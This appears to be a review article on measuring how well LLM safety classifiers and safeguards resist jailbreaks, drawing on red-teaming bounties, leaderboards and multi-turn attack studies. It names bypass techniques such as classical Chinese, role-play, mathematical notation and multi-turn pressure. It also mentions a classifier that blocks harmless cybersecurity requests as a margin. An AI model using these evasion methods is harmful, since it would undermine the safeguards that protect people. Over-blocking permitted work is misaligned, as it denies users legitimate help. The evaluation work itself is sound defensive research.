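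RouteGuard sends each text to one or more of five small classifiers, which specialize in agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, social risks and non-violent misconduct. Mo and colleagues argue that a single model does worse because different threats need conflicting decision boundaries, but their results give this only limited support. On texts from familiar sources, RouteGuard beat the best single model by 0.1 points of F1 on detecting unsafe texts and by less than half a point on naming the violation. On texts from unfamiliar sources, it did much better than the single Qwen3Guard model but barely better than Llama Guard at detecting unsafe texts, so the choice of starting model mattered about as much as splitting the task.

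This benchmark dates from May 2026, but the existing classifiers in it are mostly from 2024 and 2025. The same is true of the guard models that *UniGuard* (October 2026) uses for comparison, which include Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, so results on those models are still relevant. Independent tests of classifiers released in 2026 are much harder to find. *TRACE* lists 2.80 million training samples for one of them, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, drawn from a public collection and the company's own data. The best results for DARWIN-Guard, also from 2026, come from its developers, and even in their tests a quarter of the attacks kept out of training succeeded.

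One report from production suggests that newer classifiers fail in familiar ways. The security company Sangfor deployed a guard model on 30 March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records in two languages. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how a monitoring system looked for threats that got past the model between April and June. The researchers selected six for further study. Three were new disguises: classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation. The other three were kinds of content the model's training hadn't covered, including help with gambling. Because the researchers chose these six, they can't be used to estimate how often the classifier failed, but both new disguises and new subjects caused problems within three months.

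### Language and length as domains

Classical Chinese got past a classifier trained on bilingual data, so listing a language as supported is little evidence that a classifier can handle its older or less common forms. Most of the tests above, those by Young and by Bassani and Sanchez, used only English. Young cites earlier work in which guard models did consistently worse in other languages. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes the Nemotron guard as multilingual and trained on synthetic data. The guard's 60.7% accuracy in Young's tests doesn't measure how well it handles the other languages it is meant to cover.

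A tester can treat each language as a domain by translating the same texts and having a fluent speaker check every label. Each language also needs its own threshold. Translation alone may still not account for local rules and references. The Korean version of FORTRESS, for example, changed place names.

The effect of length depends on what the extra text contains. Kang and colleagues found that 12 of 14 classifiers on code and 13 of 14 on cybersecurity did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions, with an average gain of over 5 points of F1. They left out five classifiers whose scores were too low to compare. They attribute the gain to the added context. For example, a chatbot's answer that explains how to carry out an attack reveals the purpose of a vague request.

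In Kramár and colleagues' tests, by contrast, extra length made violations harder to detect, because the surrounding code hid them instead of providing more evidence of them. The two results can't be compared directly, because the classifiers and texts differ, and conversations differ from single requests in more than length. A cleaner test would surround the same harmful request with increasing amounts of harmless text from the domain, such as forum posts or program code, and do the same with harmless requests.

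## From a classifier's score to the safety of a deployed system

Robust error describes one classifier and one list of permitted edits. An operator needs to know how likely an attacker is to get harmful help from the whole product. Four things separate that from the score:

- Attackers can alter text in ways the tester never tried.
- The classifier is usually one safeguard among several.
- A message that gets past every safeguard may still not produce a useful answer.
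- Operators can notice an attack and respond to it.

Untested attacks make a product less safe than one would expect from its classifier's score. The other differences between the test and the deployed product usually make the product safer, but an edit test can't measure by how much.

### After a message gets past the classifier

A disguise that hides a request from a classifier can also make the chatbot less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two disguises of a kind that had got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An edit test would count both disguises as equally successful.

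Defenders can't rely on this loss of accuracy, because newer research cited in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappears as models become more capable.

Operators can also block accounts that keep setting off the classifier. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account blocked. Without blocking, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With blocking, the attacker has about a 2% chance of succeeding before losing the account, and needs about 50 accounts to get back to 63%. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, which the classifier does not affect.

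Operators can fix a weakness only if they learn about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who leads the non-profit FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that reporting weaknesses is harder than it should be. Researchers who find a way past a chatbot's safeguards face inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements, and their search may break the developer's usage rules.

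### When miss rates multiply

Suppose a filter and the chatbot's own safety training each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that 1% of attacks succeed. This is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the other. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between misses is ρ, the share of attacks that get past both is

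$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

For two layers that each miss 10%, the correlation makes a large difference:

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that get past both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 |

Misses can be correlated even if neither layer affects the other, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attacks are plain and 100 are well disguised, and each layer misses 2% of the plain ones and 82% of the disguised ones. Each layer then misses 10% overall. If the layers fail independently within each group, about 68 attacks get past both, nearly seven times the 10 predicted by multiplying the overall miss rates. An attacker who sends only disguised messages succeeds 67% of the time.

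The formula also assumes that either layer can block a message alone. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little computing screens every message and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more, which decides whether to block them. The second classifier can't catch an attack that the first doesn't pass on, so misses add up instead of multiplying. If the first fails to pass on 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the cascade misses 2% + 98% × 10% = 11.8%. A cascade is meant to save computing, but the developer has to set the first classifier's threshold low enough to keep the added misses small.

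### A cascade in production

The system that Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, is a cascade of this kind. A linear probe checks every exchange while the chatbot is writing its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both the request and the answer. The final score combines the raw scores of the two:

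$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table compares the system with three earlier designs. A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
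|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The last design's reported 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four designs. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the original pair of classifiers.

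The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial in which the system scored real traffic without affecting what users received. In a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 on for further checking and the system would refuse about 500. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% reported for an earlier version of the classifiers, but its own implementation of that design refused 0.073%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the new one. The 0.05% includes any harmful exchanges the system was right to refuse, so it isn't a false positive rate.

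Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe and the external classifiers on the same kind of data, but the probe reads the chatbot's activations instead of the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weights for combining the scores using the same exchanges they tested on, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

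This is good evidence that a probe adds something a second text classifier doesn't. It doesn't show that a probe and a text classifier fail independently, because the correlation is calculated over all the attempts, while security depends on the few that both miss. An attacker who can test messages against the combined system will look for those.

### What the red-teamers had to achieve

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. Each had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Language models graded every answer against a list of key points taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer succeeded if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and an attack was universal if it succeeded on all eight questions.

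No attack was universal by this definition, but one was a high-risk vulnerability, so it must have succeeded on six or seven questions. Finding it took 30 hours. An attack that extracted a complete answer to only one question would not have counted, although some attackers may need only one answer.

The final system also had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but this is weak evidence that it is stronger than the others. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. Even if these were found independently, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different chatbots, and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades.

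Participants in the bounty programme didn't find a universal attack on the version of the cascade that had no probe either. Experts outside the programme then found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. The result therefore depended on who was attacking and with what tools, which is a reason for caution about the final system's result too.

### Measuring safeguards by the cost of breaking them

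In a report FAR.AI published in July 2026, Timm and colleagues measure safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past them. They sent attacks to commercial chatbots through APIs, so the results reflect each developer's safeguards as a whole, including the model's training and any filters around it, and can't show how well any one classifier works.

The attacks combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. The team assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area, then on 24 others, and dropped it from an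 area if it worked on fewer than half.

| Product | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The difference between the products is too large to be chance, but the dollar figures are imprecise. One product had no successes in 1,000 random attacks, so the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 0.3%, about one-twentieth of the 6.3% observed on Grok. The estimated costs differ by a factor of about 245, so much of that gap probably comes from the price of running each model and how the team calculated the lower bound. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker has their tools, and they say the figures are better for comparing products than as actual prices.

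The counts of universal attacks for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a sample of 600 responses, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the successes that people identified. If they missed successes evenly across attacks, an attack that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fail to count as universal. For biology they missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. This makes it harder to tell whether the drop in universal guided attacks on biology, from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, is a real improvement.

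Some of Claude Fable 5's resistance may come from blocking harmless requests. Anthropic says its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk cybersecurity requests as a precaution, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. All of FAR.AI's test requests were harmful, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how often harmless requests are blocked. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for testing versions of their classifiers, so Anthropic had probably also had a chance to fix weaknesses that FAR.AI knew about.

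### A minimum standard and stronger attackers

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, an attempt to set a lower limit, requires that no known or easily found version of the listed attacks reliably gets a product to give practical help with weapons or cyberattacks.

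Failing the standard is strong evidence of a problem, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence of safety. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and the first version leaves out any attack that adapts to the product's replies.

Tests of OpenAI's models show how much adaptive attacks can matter. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal attack on GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. FAR.AI later found none on the same model, but OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's account of OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute found universal attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing before release. OpenAI says it fixed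 those attacks. FAR.AI may have found no universal attacks because OpenAI's fixes worked, or because only an adaptive attacker would find the remaining weaknesses.

The budgets also differ. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal attacks on GPT-5.6. At an assumed one dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched another public comparison, a tracker of safety tests, in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under prolonged pressure in those tests.

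### One message or a whole conversation

A test that sends one message at a time can rank products differently from a test that lets the attacker reply. Cisco compared the two on 15 commercial models in May 2026, using about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* gives these attack success rates:

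| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | not reported | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | low single digits | nearly 25% |
| Claude models | low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | relatively high | about 8% |

Claude had the best results on single messages, but Nova 2 Lite had the best in conversations. Someone who relied on the single-message test would have picked the wrong model for a product that allows long conversations. Turning on reasoning roughly halved Grok's success rate in conversations, so test results for the right model may not hold if the operator runs that model with different settings.

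Some increase is expected because each turn gives the attacker another chance, but those extra chances can't explain why all three Nova models did better in conversations than on single messages. The two sets of tests probably differed in the content of their requests as well as in the number of turns.

In Help Net Security's article, Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat research, says of products with additional safeguards that "Guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it." She argues that the underlying model limits how safe the finished product can be. Cisco's percentages therefore can't be read as success rates against products that add their own filters.

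### How serious a bypass is

An attack success rate counts every disallowed text equally, but a bypass that reveals something available in any textbook is less serious than one that helps an expert attack a power grid. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, raised this objection to FAR.AI's leaderboard. WIRED quotes him as saying that the results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because bypasses differ in severity. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check how accurate the answers were or how much the answers would help an attacker, but argue that any universal bypass in such dangerous areas warrants better safeguards.

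The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft severity rating in November 2026. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes it as a common way to rate attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it wouldn't settle the disagreement over chemistry and biology. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it gives each bypass four scores from 0 to 3:

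| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much the attacker can do beyond what existing tools allow |
| Capability scope | How many kinds of cyberattack the bypass helps with |
| Ease of deployment | How little skill and human effort the attacker needs |
| Ease of discovery | How easily the attacker can find the bypass |

Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other factors can raise or lower the rating. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then.

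The rating of a bypass can fall even if the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic, which proposed a similar scale in July 2026, gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. At that time, a bypass that let a model find the flaw would have given attackers something new. The same bypass would now score zero for capability gain, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

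Testers should report a classifier's results for severe and mild violations separately. A 5% attack success rate is much less serious when the successes are insults than when they are requests for new malware, even though the robust error is the same.

### Whether narrow tests are worth running

The best argument for a narrow test is that a tester can repeat it exactly. If an update makes a classifier miss misspelled messages it used to catch, a fixed set of such messages will reveal this within minutes and show which component to fix. Human red-teaming is too slow and variable to do this after every update. Cisco recommends holding back a release if the success rate of attacks rises by 3 percentage points in any of the three most damaging categories. If that rate starts at about 10%, a tester using separate random samples needs about 770 prompts per version to distinguish a 3-point rise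 from chance at the usual 95% level. Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces that number.

Random testing also covers attacks that many people can carry out. Random combinations of public techniques were enough to get past two of the four products in FAR.AI's main comparison, so a developer could have found those weaknesses without hiring an expert. Across ten combinations of product and risk area, the success rates of random and guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means exactly the same order. But both sets of attacks used the same building blocks, and the ten combinations covered only two products. The correlation supports using random search to find weak areas before an expert examines them, but it doesn't show that either method predicts what an attacker with different techniques would achieve.

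Critics reply that a good score on a narrow test can create false confidence. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had allowed fewer than 10% of automated single-message attacks. Young's finding that Qwen3Guard did far worse on new prompts than on public ones raises a similar concern. Business Standard reports that Anthropic itself warned in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use. The company recommends simulating whole conversations and failing a model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

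Developers can also raise a classifier's score without improving the product. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting to a limited set of cases. They also found that bugs in the software around a classifier could let attacks through, which no test of the classifier alone would reveal.

These arguments mostly concern different uses of the same test. A failure on a valid altered text is a weakness, whatever other safeguards the product has. A rise in failures after an update is a good reason to delay the release. A low failure rate is much weaker evidence, because the attacks that matter may not have been tested. Choosing between two products by their scores is even riskier, as Cisco's rankings show.

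The risk of judging a deployed system by its classifier's score depends on how closely scores under misspellings, word swaps and similar edits correlate with red-teaming results. FAR.AI compared two ways of choosing attacks from one toolkit, and Cisco compared single messages with conversations, so neither answers this question. A direct study would run the same edit test on many deployed systems, set every system to the same false positive rate, and then give red-teamers equal time and rewards to attack each one. It would need many systems because a correlation across ten has to exceed about 0.63 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and even across Cisco's fifteen it has to exceed about 0.51.
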